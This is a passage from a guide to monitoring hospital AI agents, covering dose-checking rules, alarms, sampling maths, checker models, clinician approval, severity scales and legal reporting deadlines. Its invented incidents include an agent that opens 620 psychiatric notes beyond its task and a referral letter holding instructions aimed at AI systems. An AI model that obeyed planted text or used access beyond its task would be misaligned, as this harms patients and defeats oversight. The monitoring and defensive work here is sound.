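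Logging at the boundary captures the agent's version only if the vendor sends it. A version number doesn't reveal how the product works, so a vendor has little reason to withhold it. The hospital can ask the vendor to include the agent release and model name in every tool call, and can set the integration layer to reject calls without them.

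## Detecting a deviation while the agent runs

A good trace helps investigators afterwards, but to detect a deviation during a run, a person or a program has to examine the agent's actions as it works. A hospital can block forbidden actions with fixed rules, watch for changes in how often the agent acts, have experts review a sample of its work, use a second model to check the agent, give staff a feedback button, or have a clinician approve each action.

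The table applies these detectors to the invented renewal agent, which, after an update, writes the wrong dose in ten of its 2,000 daily renewals. The rates in the second column are also invented.

| Detector | Assumption | When it first finds a wrong dose | False alarms and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that blocks any change in daily dose | Program checks every renewal | At once, before it reaches a patient | Almost none |
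| Alarm on unusual numbers of renewals or hand-overs | Alarm at three standard deviations | Probably never | About one false alarm a year per measure |
| Expert review of 100 renewals a day | Reviewers spot 70% of errors | After three days on average | Few false alarms; over three hours of work a day |
| Second model checks every renewal | Flags 95% of wrong renewals and 2% of correct ones | Within hours | About 40 false alarms a day |
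| Feedback button | Staff flag 2% of wrong renewals and 0.1% of correct ones | After five days on average | About two false alarms a day |
| Clinician approves every renewal | Clinicians spot a third of errors | On the first day, but most wrong doses still go out | Few false alarms; about 17 hours of work a day |

A different fault would change the order. If the update had led the agent to tell patients to take a morning tablet at night, the rule on doses would miss the error, and the reviewers or the second model would be more likely to catch it.

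### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can stop even the first wrong renewal, because a program checks every action instead of waiting for a pattern of errors. For the invented agent, the integration layer would compare each renewal with the active prescription and block any change in the total daily dose. The rule should run outside the agent so that an update to the agent can't remove it.

Some limits are easier to turn into rules than others. Utah bars its renewal system from issuing new prescriptions and changing treatment plans, and also, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, from handling controlled substances. A program can detect controlled substances by checking a drug list, and new prescriptions by checking the patient's earlier ones. A changed treatment plan is harder to detect. Changing a dose clearly changes the plan, but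 renewing a drug for 90 days might also change it if the patient's cardiologist meant to stop the drug the following week.

The number of false alarms depends on how carefully someone writes the rule. Suppose in 1% of renewals, or 20 a day, the agent correctly replaces one 20-milligram tablet with two 10-milligram tablets because of a shortage. A rule that compares tablet strengths would block those 20 along with the ten real errors, so two out of three alarms would be false. A rule that compares total daily doses would avoid these false alarms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

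The rule on doses works only because somebody foresaw a changed dose. If the update instead made the agent stop checking kidney test results before renewing prescriptions, every dose would be right and the rule wouldn't detect the error. Another rule could require a recent test result before the EHR accepts the renewal, but somebody would have to foresee that error too.

A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing, since a broken rule and a faultless agent both produce no alarms. The hospital can test for this by sending a wrong renewal for a fictitious patient through the system every morning and confirming that the rule blocks it.

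### Changes in action rates

An alarm on action rates compares how often the agent does something with how often it normally does it, so nobody has to foresee the particular fault. Such an alarm suits runaway behaviour. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, give the example of a loop that sets off 10,000 unintended calls to other software, which the alarm could detect in minutes.

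An alarm on the number of renewals wouldn't detect the invented agent's fault, because the agent still renews 2,000 prescriptions a day. An alarm on the number of hand-overs could detect other faults. At the Utah pilot's rate of 28%, the agent would hand over about 780 of 2,780 requests a day, and chance alone would give that count a standard deviation of about 24 (√(2,780 × 0.28 × 0.72)). An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the count fell below 709 or rose above 851. It would go off by chance about once a year.

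Suppose 150 of the 780 hand-overs are for missing lab results, and an update makes the agent stop checking for them. Hand-overs fall to 630, and the alarm goes off on the first day. But ten wrong doses a day would not lower the count enough to set off the alarm, even if each came from a skipped hand-over.

False alarms add up across agents. A health system that tracks 20 measures on each of 40 agents has 800 alarms, which would produce about two false alarms a day if set at three standard deviations and 36 a day if set at two. Real numbers also vary more than this calculation assumes, because Mondays are busy and flu seasons differ. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks removes some of that variation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person who monitors exceptions needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. A rate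 alarm detects only unusual numbers, so someone still has to look at the actions behind them.

Rare actions are harder to monitor. If a home-monitoring agent normally alerts a nurse twice a day, it will have a day with no alerts about once a week by chance. Three silent days in a row would be strong evidence of a fault, since they have only about a 0.25% chance of occurring normally, but by then the nurse may have missed six patients. A rule that flags any dangerous reading without an alert would catch the first missed patient.

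Comparing each week with the one before can also miss a gradual change. If hand-overs fall by 1% a week, the daily count drops by only about eight each week, well within the normal variation. After ten weeks the daily count is down by about 75, enough to set off the alarm if the hospital compares it with the count at launch.

### Reviewing a sample

Expert reviewers can find faults that nobody has written a rule for, but they see only part of the agent's work. Suppose clinicians check 100 randomly chosen renewals a day. If a share p of renewals is wrong, the chance that one renewal is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n renewals are all correct is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing at least one error is:

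1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.5% of the agent's renewals are wrong, reviewers need to check 598 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A shadow run before launch needs the same number, but it checks every case. Reviewers who check 100 cases a day need six days, and the agent writes about 60 wrong renewals in that time. They will usually find an error sooner, since the first one turns up after 200 cases on average, or two days.

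Reviewers also miss errors. If they spot only 70%, the chance of finding an error in any one case falls from 0.5% to 0.35%. They then need to review 855 cases, which takes nearly nine days, for a 95% chance of detection. The table shows the time needed to reach that 95% chance and how many wrong renewals the agent has written by then.

| Reviews a day | Work at two minutes each | Reviewers spot every error | Reviewers spot 70% | Reviewers spot a third |
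|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 30 days, 300 wrong | 43 days, 430 wrong | 90 days, 900 wrong |
| 100 | 3.3 hours | 6 days, 60 wrong | 9 days, 90 wrong | 18 days, 180 wrong |
| 500 | 17 hours | 1.2 days, 12 wrong | 1.7 days, 17 wrong | 3.6 days, 36 wrong |

These figures assume that the reviewers finish each day's sample on the same day. If they go through last week's renewals every Monday, the agent can write up to 70 more wrong doses before they look.

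A rarer fault takes longer to find but affects about the same number of patients before reviewers find it. If one renewal in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers who check 100 renewals a day and miss no errors would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of catching one. In that time, the agent would write 60 wrong doses, or one every five days. The number of patients affected depends on the share of renewals that reviewers check and how many of the errors in them they spot.

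A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent is working correctly. If the agent gets ten doses wrong a day, there is a 61% chance that the 100 renewals reviewed that day are all correct. Even if a fault affected 3% of renewals, or 60 patients a day, the sample would contain no errors about one day in twenty.

Reviewers can find more errors if they know which cases are riskier. In the invented trace, the wrong dose matched a prescription that a doctor had stopped. If 200 of the daily renewals are for patients with a stopped prescription, and all ten errors are among them, reviewers who check 100 of those 200 would find about five errors on the first day. But if the errors are all outside that group, they would find none. A reasonable compromise is to choose half of the cases for review from those that look riskiest and the other half at random.

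### The thresholds in a chatbot protocol

*A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* (Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues, 2025) sets out review thresholds for a ChatGPT-based chatbot that tells patients at a Malaysian hospital how to clear their bowels before a colonoscopy. The chatbot only gives advice, but patients receive its answers without a clinician checking each one first.

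Clinicians review a random 10% of sessions each week. What happens next depends on the kind of error:

- A critical error is advice that could directly cause physical harm, such as a wrong interval between laxative doses. A single one suspends the affected module and leads to an urgent review by the safety officer and the trial's data monitoring committee.
- A major error is advice that could make the preparation materially worse, such as laxative timing that is wrong by more than six hours. If 1% or more of audited sessions in a rolling two-week window contain one, the team analyses the root cause, corrects the chatbot's content and audits 25% of sessions until the rate falls below the threshold.
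- A minor error is something like ambiguous wording. If more than 5% of audited sessions contain one in two consecutive reviews, the team refines the content and monitors it more closely.

The protocol links each kind of error to an action in advance, which many plans for AI tools don't do. But the trial is too small for its percentages to mean much. Only 48 patients are due to use the chatbot, so if each has one session, a 10% sample is about five sessions in the whole trial. One major error would be 20% of that sample, far above the 1% threshold. If the chatbot made errors in 10% of sessions, five audits would have only a 41% chance of finding one. The trial has other checks, including automated logs and a way for patients to flag confusing answers.

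As a plan for a trial, the protocol can't show how often the team reached a threshold or whether the thresholds protected anyone.

A hospital that copied the 1% threshold for the renewal agent would have the opposite problem. Ten wrong doses in 2,000 is 0.5%, so the agent could run for months without reaching the threshold. The rule on critical errors would work, because a doubled dose could directly harm a patient and a 10% weekly sample of 14,000 renewals would almost certainly include at least one such error. The hospital has to classify wrong doses as critical beforehand, or someone under pressure to keep the agent running may call them major instead.

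Suspension after one critical error would also stop agents that are otherwise good. If such an agent makes a critical error in one renewal out of 10,000, a hospital that checks a 10% sample would suspend it about every 50 days. The clinicians who take over would make some errors too. A hospital could accept these suspensions while an agent is new. Once it knows the agent's normal error rate, it could replace automatic suspension with an immediate review for some kinds of error.

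The protocol is less clear about whether the chatbot's model version can change. It describes the chatbot as a locked local deployment that outside updates can't change, but also says that the chatbot uses OpenAI's web interface or API and that the team will record any change of model version. A hospital that relies on a locked version needs to know which description is correct.

### A second model as a checker

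The Duke white paper by Joyce and colleagues lists "AI checking AI" as one way to detect drift or anomalies. A second model can read every renewal or message, which no hospital could afford to have clinicians do. It can also find problems that are hard to define with rules.

There is some experimental evidence that such checks help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group saw both a second-model check and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The check was a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating by three models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval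 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes a model makes on its own.

False alarms are the main difficulty when real errors are rare. If the second model flags 95% of wrong renewals and 2% of correct ones, it produces about 49 flags a day for the invented agent, of which only nine or ten are real. A pharmacist can read them in about an hour and a half, at two minutes each, which is a good use of their time. If the model instead flags 10% of correct renewals, it produces more than 200 flags a day, of which fewer than one in twenty is real, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

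The models may also share a weakness, so a list that mixes active and stopped prescriptions could mislead both. A model from another company, given the active prescription separately, is less likely to repeat the mistake. Even the original model may identify an error when asked to check its work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found that the AI model AMIE corrected its hallucinations when they asked about them, though they already knew what to ask about.

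A simple comparison is cheaper and more reliable than a second model for checking doses, but a second model is more useful for checking what the agent writes to patients.

### Feedback from staff

Joyce and colleagues suggest giving users an easy way to report odd outputs, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety-reporting form, and its dashboards track AI-related events by tool, location and severity. The dashboards adjust these counts for usage, so that heavy use alone doesn't make a tool look dangerous.

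Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush, a health system in Chicago, told Becker's Hospital Review that front-line staff need "their spidey sense turned on all the time" so they can report when AI goes wrong. This is a lot to ask of staff who, by his own account, are focused on their work, and it assumes that they can see the problem.

A button is easier to use than an incident form, but it collects many complaints that have nothing to do with a deviation. If staff press it for 2% of wrong renewals and 0.1% of correct ones, the invented fault adds one press every five days to a background of two a day, which nobody would notice in a chart of the totals. The button should therefore offer a separate choice for "wrong drug, dose or patient", and someone should read every one of those reports the same day. The button should also appear wherever staff see the agent's work, and that work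 should be labelled as the agent's. Community pharmacists won't see the hospital's button, so they need a phone number.

Hospitals can also monitor how staff use an agent's work, without asking them for feedback. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used EHR audit logs to study 75 healthcare professionals at a New York City health system. These professionals used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies, and usage rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the model's instructions. A sudden fall in how often clinicians accept an agent's work could be an early warning of a deviation. But low use has other causes too, since 80% of the messages that the AI drafted replies to never got any response.

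### Human approval before each action

At UCHealth, an order that AI prepares goes through only if a clinician accepts it. This protects patients from a mistake only if the clinician notices it, and in experiments clinicians often don't.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four. Ninety percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

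Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received recommendations with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 28 points per flawed case if the whole loss came from those three.

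Experienced reviewers seem better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

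The cardiology study is more encouraging. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but cardiologists who worked with the model usually identified them, and working with it led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists were assessing complex cases, so they may have read more closely than physicians clearing a message inbox. The 6.5% also includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out some they missed.

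Errors were much more common in these experiments, appearing in 4 of 18 drafts in the message study and 12 of 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammogram study, compared with 1 in 200 for the invented renewal agent. Clinicians who almost never find an error have less reason to keep looking, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. But comparing two doses to approve a renewal is much easier than making a diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so showing the old and new doses side by side should help. It also reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, so the approval screen should leave out the agent's written reasoning, "Dose unchanged".

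If clinicians approved all of the invented agent's renewals and missed two thirds of the errors, six or seven wrong doses would still reach patients every day. But there would be a 98% chance that they caught at least one error on the first day (1 − (2/3)^10, if the misses are independent). Approval can therefore reveal a problem quickly even if it lets most wrong doses through, but only if the hospital learns about the correction. A clinician who changes 20 milligrams back to 10 without reporting it protects only that patient, so the EHR should automatically count and report every dose that a clinician corrects.

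Approving 2,000 renewals a day at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. Poor output makes approval slower. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted messages leave physicians with more editing. For each renewal, the agent may search the chart several times but takes only one action that affects the patient, so a person can approve that action and let the searches run without approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it is impossible to approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task, but that claim is too strong for renewals.

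The paper sensibly advises matching oversight to the stakes. A hospital could require approval for actions involving blood thinners, insulin or patients with kidney disease, and rely on rules and spot checks for the rest.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human oversight as a control that needs testing like any other. A hospital can test it by adding wrong renewals to the approval queue, using fictitious patients so that a missed error can't hurt anyone. If clinicians catch 14 of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, though the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The same test can measure the detection rate of the people who review samples, which would otherwise be a guess in the sampling calculation.

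Utah reduces human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician first checks renewals for 250 patients before the renewals go to a pharmacy, and physicians then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Fortune (2026) instead reports a review of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, followed by a 10% check. The difference affects the chance of catching a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.5% of renewals, reviewers who make no mistakes have a 71% chance of finding it in 250 renewals and a 99% chance in 1,000.

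The choice of reviewer also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the 91% agreement rate from the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

### Drift detection is usually missing

A hospital shouldn't assume that an agent can detect its own drift. Vatsal and colleagues counted drift detection as missing from 48 of the 49 studies they reviewed, including any study that claimed to have a mechanism but gave no concrete procedure or evaluation. A buyer should apply the same standard and ask to see the mechanism work.

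Research on testing agents has a similar gap. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether they remain reliable over time. These counts don't measure how good the methods are.

A hospital can build its own simple drift check by running the agent every night on a fixed set of renewal requests for fictitious patients and comparing its answers with the correct ones. By the same calculation as for reviewed samples, about 600 requests would usually expose a fault that affects 0.5% of renewals, provided the fictitious charts resemble real ones. If the set includes many patients with stopped prescriptions at other doses, far fewer requests would be enough to find the fault in the invented example.

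The check should compare the drug, the dose and whether the agent handed over, rather than the wording, which will vary from one run to the next. Mirto and colleagues say that tests of agents in general have to define how much variation is acceptable. The version tested at night also has to be the one used on real patients, which the hospital can confirm from the trace. The check could expose the fault before the clinics open, even if the vendor hasn't announced an update.

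### Alerts for the renewal agent

The following thresholds are invented. They use a low threshold wherever a single event could mean that a patient has the wrong medicine.

| Signal | Threshold | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total daily dose | One | Block the renewal and pause the agent |
| Renewal without a required lab result | One | Block the renewal and send it to the clinic |
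| Nightly test on fictitious patients | One wrong drug or dose | Keep the agent off until someone explains it |
| Review of 100 renewals a day | One critical error | Pause the agent |
| Doses corrected by clinicians at approval | One | Check the trace within the hour |
| Button press for wrong drug, dose or patient | One | Check the trace the same day |
| Hand-overs compared with the same weekday at launch | Three standard deviations | Check the version and settings the same day |
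| Second model's flags on patient messages | Twice the usual daily number | Read a sample of flagged messages the same day |

A low threshold for pausing is appropriate for this agent because stopping it by mistake does little harm. An alert about the home-monitoring agent should instead call in a nurse, and the agent should keep running until the nurse has taken over.

The hospital should review the thresholds after the first month and count how many alerts led to a real finding. If only one in 50 did, the team can tighten a badly written rule or drop a measure that never helps. The team should be slower to raise the threshold for changed doses, even if that alert has never gone off.

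## Escalating an event inside and outside the hospital

Once someone suspects a deviation, the hospital has to decide who hears about it, how soon, and what each person may do. Suppose a community pharmacist phones on a Saturday evening because a patient's blood-pressure tablets have doubled in strength. The on-call hospital pharmacist can stop the renewal agent without asking anyone. She then needs an escalation path, which is a written list of whom to call, in what order and by when, and what each person may decide.

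Published guidance leaves hospitals to write most of the escalation path themselves. Joyce and colleagues say significant AI events should reach the governance body, and senior leaders when warranted. They report that Duke Health escalates high-severity events to its AI governance leaders "in a timely fashion", but that wording is too vague for staff to decide whether to wake the chief medical officer at 2 a.m.

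### Why possible harm has to count

Many hospitals grade medication errors with an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It runs from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient is a B. Because the grade reflects what happened to the patient, it is a poor guide to what staff should do about the agent, which may already be writing another wrong dose.

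Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent writes ten wrong doses a day, and one wrong dose in 20 causes harm that needs treatment. There is about a 60% chance that none of the first day's doses causes such harm (0.95^10), so a hospital that graded events only by actual harm would probably call the event minor that day. On average, the first harmful dose would be the 20th wrong one, and that patient might take the tablets for a week before falling.

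The common definition of a patient-safety event, as Joyce and colleagues give it, already includes anything with the potential to cause harm. Duke's clinical reviewers record the potential for harm even when someone prevented the harm, and its dashboards separate harm, mitigated harm and near misses.

Almost any error could kill a patient in rare circumstances, so if staff counted every imaginable harm, every event would go to the top of the scale and people would stop taking the scale seriously. A workable limit is the worst outcome that a clinician would expect in at least one of 100 patients who had the same error. For a doubled dose of lisinopril, that might be a faint or a fall that needs treatment, while for a doubled dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, it would be life-threatening bleeding.

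### A severity scale

The following scale is invented. Staff answer three questions and add up the points, and the total is the level, from 1 to 5.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| What is the worst harm, whether it has happened or a clinician would expect it in one of 100 such patients? | 1 for passing discomfort, a short delay in care, or records opened without need inside the hospital; 2 for harm that needs treatment, or private information sent outside; 3 for death, or lasting or life-threatening injury |
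| How many patients does it affect? | 0 if a search has found only one; 1 if there are more, or nobody knows yet |
| Can the agent still act? | 0 if someone has stopped it and checked; 1 if it is running, or nobody knows |

If a patient has died or suffered a lasting injury, the event is Level 5 whatever its total score. A deviation that couldn't have hurt anyone, such as a reminder sent five minutes late, goes in the log without a score.

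When an answer is unknown, responders assume the worse one, so the first score will often be too high. This is deliberate, because calling off a response is easier than starting one six hours late. Anyone may raise the level, but only the person in charge may lower it, and they must record which fact changed.

The scale adds up quantities that have no common unit. A single life-threatening error by an agent that staff have already stopped scores 3, the same as a minor error that is still spreading. This is acceptable because staff only need the score to decide whom to call, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of harm.

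Here is how the scale classifies three invented events:

| Event | Harm | Patients | Still acting | Level at first | Level once the agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist catches one doubled dose of lisinopril | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pharmacies dispense ten wrong doses, one of them warfarin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| A scheduling agent reads the psychiatric notes of 620 patients without needing them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

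The caught dose starts at Level 4, although nobody has been harmed, because the hospital doesn't yet know whether it is the only one. If a search of the traces finds no others, it drops to Level 2. If the search finds ten, the hospital is dealing with the second event and has already called the right people.

With ten wrong doses, the number of patients adds a point to the score and makes it more likely that one of the drugs is dangerous. Staff should score the patient at greatest risk, here the one on warfarin.

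The event involving 620 psychiatric histories is only Level 3 because, as far as anyone knows, the notes stayed inside the hospital and no patient needs help that night. A privacy officer might reasonably argue for a higher level. If the trace shows that the agent sent the notes to an outside address, the harm score rises to 2 and the event to Level 4.

### Who gets the call

The times in this table are illustrative. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. Anyone on the agent's stop list may stop the agent at any level, without waiting for a score.

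| Level | Whom to call, and how soon | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both owners, by the next working day | Leave the agent running and correct the fault through the normal approval process |
| 2 | Both owners, the same day | Narrow the agent's tasks; order a search of the traces |
| 3 | Both owners within an hour, and the privacy or security officer if the event involves private data or hostile text | Keep the agent off overnight; tell the vendor to suspend deletion of its logs |
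| 4 | The on-call administrator within 15 minutes; the owners, the patient-safety lead and the vendor within an hour | Start a look-back; take clinicians off other work |
| 5 | Everyone at Level 4, plus the chief medical officer and the executive on call, within 30 minutes | Stop other agents from the same vendor or on the same model; call in extra staff; make a public statement |

A call counts only when a person answers and accepts it, because otherwise a voicemail can satisfy the plan while nobody is dealing with the event. If an owner hasn't answered within ten minutes, the caller tries the deputy and then the next person up.

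The right time limits depend on how fast the agent works:

Time limit = further wrong actions the hospital will accept ÷ wrong actions per hour.

If the escalation call comes an hour late, the hypothetical renewal agent writes about 0.4 more wrong doses on average. A hypothetical phone agent that gives 200 patients an hour the wrong fasting instructions before surgery would reach 50 of them in 15 minutes. If the hospital will accept no more than five, it has to stop the agent within 90 seconds. Escalating by phone takes longer than that, so this agent needs a control that stops it automatically.

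The number of calls should be manageable. A health system with 40 agents, each with one event a year at Level 4 or above, would make about three such calls a month, most of them outside office hours. If it makes many more than that, it should first check whether staff are scoring possible harm too freely, and then whether it has too many unreliable agents.

The hospital can also use these levels in its vendor contract by defining a critical incident as any event the hospital itself scores at Level 4 or 5.

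### One event, four responses

Suppose the technical owner opens the traces that Saturday evening and finds that the agent, besides changing doses under the new release, has been opening psychiatric notes. A referral letter it read on Friday also contains a line of instructions addressed to AI systems. The hospital now needs four responses at once. Patient-safety staff have to identify every patient with a wrong dose, and security staff have to determine whether an outsider is steering the agent. The privacy officer has to find out where the notes went, and the vendor has to explain what changed in the release.

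Stokes and Houser recommend building the response to AI incidents into a hospital's existing process for privacy breaches. The steps they list are notifying the vendor, conducting a forensic investigation, temporarily suspending the AI function, retraining, and recording the corrections. This would work well for the psychiatric notes, and staff already know the process. But a breach process starts from the data, so it would give staff no reason to phone the patient on warfarin.

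The four teams can also get in each other's way:

- Patient-safety staff want to correct the doses in the EHR at once, while security staff want to leave everything untouched until they have copied it. Exporting the ten prescriptions first takes a few minutes and satisfies both.
- Investigators need to know which notes the agent opened, but the privacy officer doesn't want another six people reading them. A list of patient numbers and note types is enough for the first night.
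- The vendor offers to restore the previous release immediately. That might cure the fault, but it could also destroy the only running copy of the version that caused it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act addresses that last conflict. After a serious incident, the provider, usually the vendor, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A hospital outside the EU can put a similar clause in its contract, requiring the vendor to tell the hospital before making such changes.

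One person should settle these conflicts quickly. For fires, floods and mass casualties, many US hospitals already use the Hospital Incident Command System, which puts a single incident commander in charge. The same principle works on a smaller scale for incidents involving an AI agent. In the invented hospital, the on-call administrator becomes the incident lead when she answers the Level 4 call. Dr Hallam, the clinical owner, comes online at 8.40 p.m. and works under her until he says that he is taking over, she agrees, and someone writes down the time.

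The incident lead should be someone with clinical responsibility whenever a patient could be physically harmed, even if the cause looks like an attack. A security officer can lead when only data is at risk, but can't judge how urgently a patient on warfarin needs a blood test. The vendor shouldn't lead, however well it knows the product, because it has an interest in how serious the event appears.

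The lead also shouldn't search traces or phone patients, because a lead who is busy with one task will lose track of the other three. The teams report every half hour and bring disagreements to the lead instead of negotiating among themselves. When two tasks compete, the one that protects a patient tonight comes first. Copying evidence comes before any repair to the agent.

### Reports to outside bodies

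The hospital's own levels don't determine what it must legally report. A near miss at Level 4 may require no report, while a privacy event at Level 2 may require 620 notification letters. Someone therefore has to check every event at Level 2 or above against the following rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health privacy | Breach affecting fewer than 500 people | Hospital tells the patients and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Patients: 60 days from discovery at the latest; HHS: 60 days after the end of the calendar year |
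| US health privacy | Breach affecting 500 or more | Hospital tells the patients and HHS at the same time, and the news media if more than 500 live in one state | 60 days from discovery at the latest |
| US health privacy | Breach at a vendor | Vendor tells the hospital | 60 days from discovery at the latest |
| US devices | Death that a device may have caused | Hospital tells the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
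| US devices | Serious injury | Hospital tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer tells the FDA | 30 days |
| US devices | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | Manufacturer tells the FDA | 5 working days |
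| EU AI Act | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider tells the national authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU and UK data protection | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Hospital tells the data-protection authority | 72 hours |
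| EU and UK data protection | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Hospital tells the people affected | Without undue delay |
| NHS in England | Patient-safety event, including a near miss | Hospital records it in the Learn from Patient Safety Events service | Promptly, under local policy |
| Devices in Great Britain | Serious incident | Manufacturer tells the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public-health threat |
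| Devices in the UK | Any suspected problem | Staff or patients use the agency's Yellow Card scheme | Voluntary |
| US voluntary channel | Device malfunction or other product problem | Hospital or clinician uses the FDA's MedWatch programme | Voluntary |

The deadlines change, so the hospital's lawyers should recheck its own version of this table at least once a year. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches to 96 hours. A hospital that plans for 72 hours would meet either limit.

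A US hospital has no duty under any of these rules to report the error the pharmacist caught, because it exposed no private information and no device injured anyone. An English hospital would record the same event as a near miss.

In the United States, whether the hospital must report the ten dispensed doses depends on whether the agent is legally a device. If it is, and a patient falls and needs surgery, the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* give the hospital ten working days to tell the manufacturer. If it isn't, the hospital doesn't have to file a federal device report.

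The wrong doses aren't a US privacy breach either, because the agent altered information, and the rule covers only acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing it. European data-protection law does cover accidental alteration when it results from a breach of security. A hospital in Dublin might therefore have 72 hours to report ten changed prescriptions to the data-protection authority, although a lawyer could argue that a faulty update is not a breach of security.

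### The agent that read too much

The third event is the hardest to classify under US law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* presumes that any use of patient information that the privacy rules don't permit is a breach. It makes an exception when a member of the workforce, or another person acting under the hospital's authority, opens a record unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and no further impermissible use or disclosure follows. The exception easily covers a clerk who clicks on the wrong chart. But a software agent is neither a member of the workforce nor a person, and it is unclear what good faith would mean for one.

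The hospital has another way to avoid notifying the patients. It can show a low probability that anyone compromised the information, using a risk assessment with at least four factors. For the 620 psychiatric notes, the assessment might go like this:

- The kind of information counts against the hospital, because the notes are sensitive and carry patients' names.
- The recipient counts in its favour if only the hospital's own software received the notes.
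- Whether anyone actually viewed the notes is arguable. The model processed the text, but perhaps no human read it.
- Mitigation counts in its favour if the vendor and the model provider confirm that they have deleted their copies.

A hospital with full traces could probably make this case. One that can't show where the text went would have trouble, because the burden of proof is on the hospital. If it failed, it would have to write to all 620 patients and tell HHS at the same time. If more than 500 of the patients live in one state, it would also have to tell the news media there. The regulation requires the letters to describe in plain language what happened, what kinds of information were involved and what patients can do to protect themselves.

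### When the clock starts

Most of the deadlines run from discovery, and hospitals can easily get that date wrong. Under the US privacy rule, a hospital discovers a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a night clerk notices the psychiatric notes on 3 March and the privacy officer hears about them on 20 March, the 60 days run from 3 March. A regulator could also argue that a hospital with a month of unread traces should have known earlier.

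A vendor that discovers a breach has up to 60 days to tell the hospital. The hospital normally then has its own 60 days to notify patients, so they might wait 120 days for a letter. If the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, however, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach and could run out before the hospital hears about it. A contract that requires the vendor to notify the hospital within 24 hours removes both problems.

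According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a device manufacturer's 30 days to report start when it receives relevant information "from any source". A phone call from the hospital therefore starts the 30 days, and the hospital should log the call.

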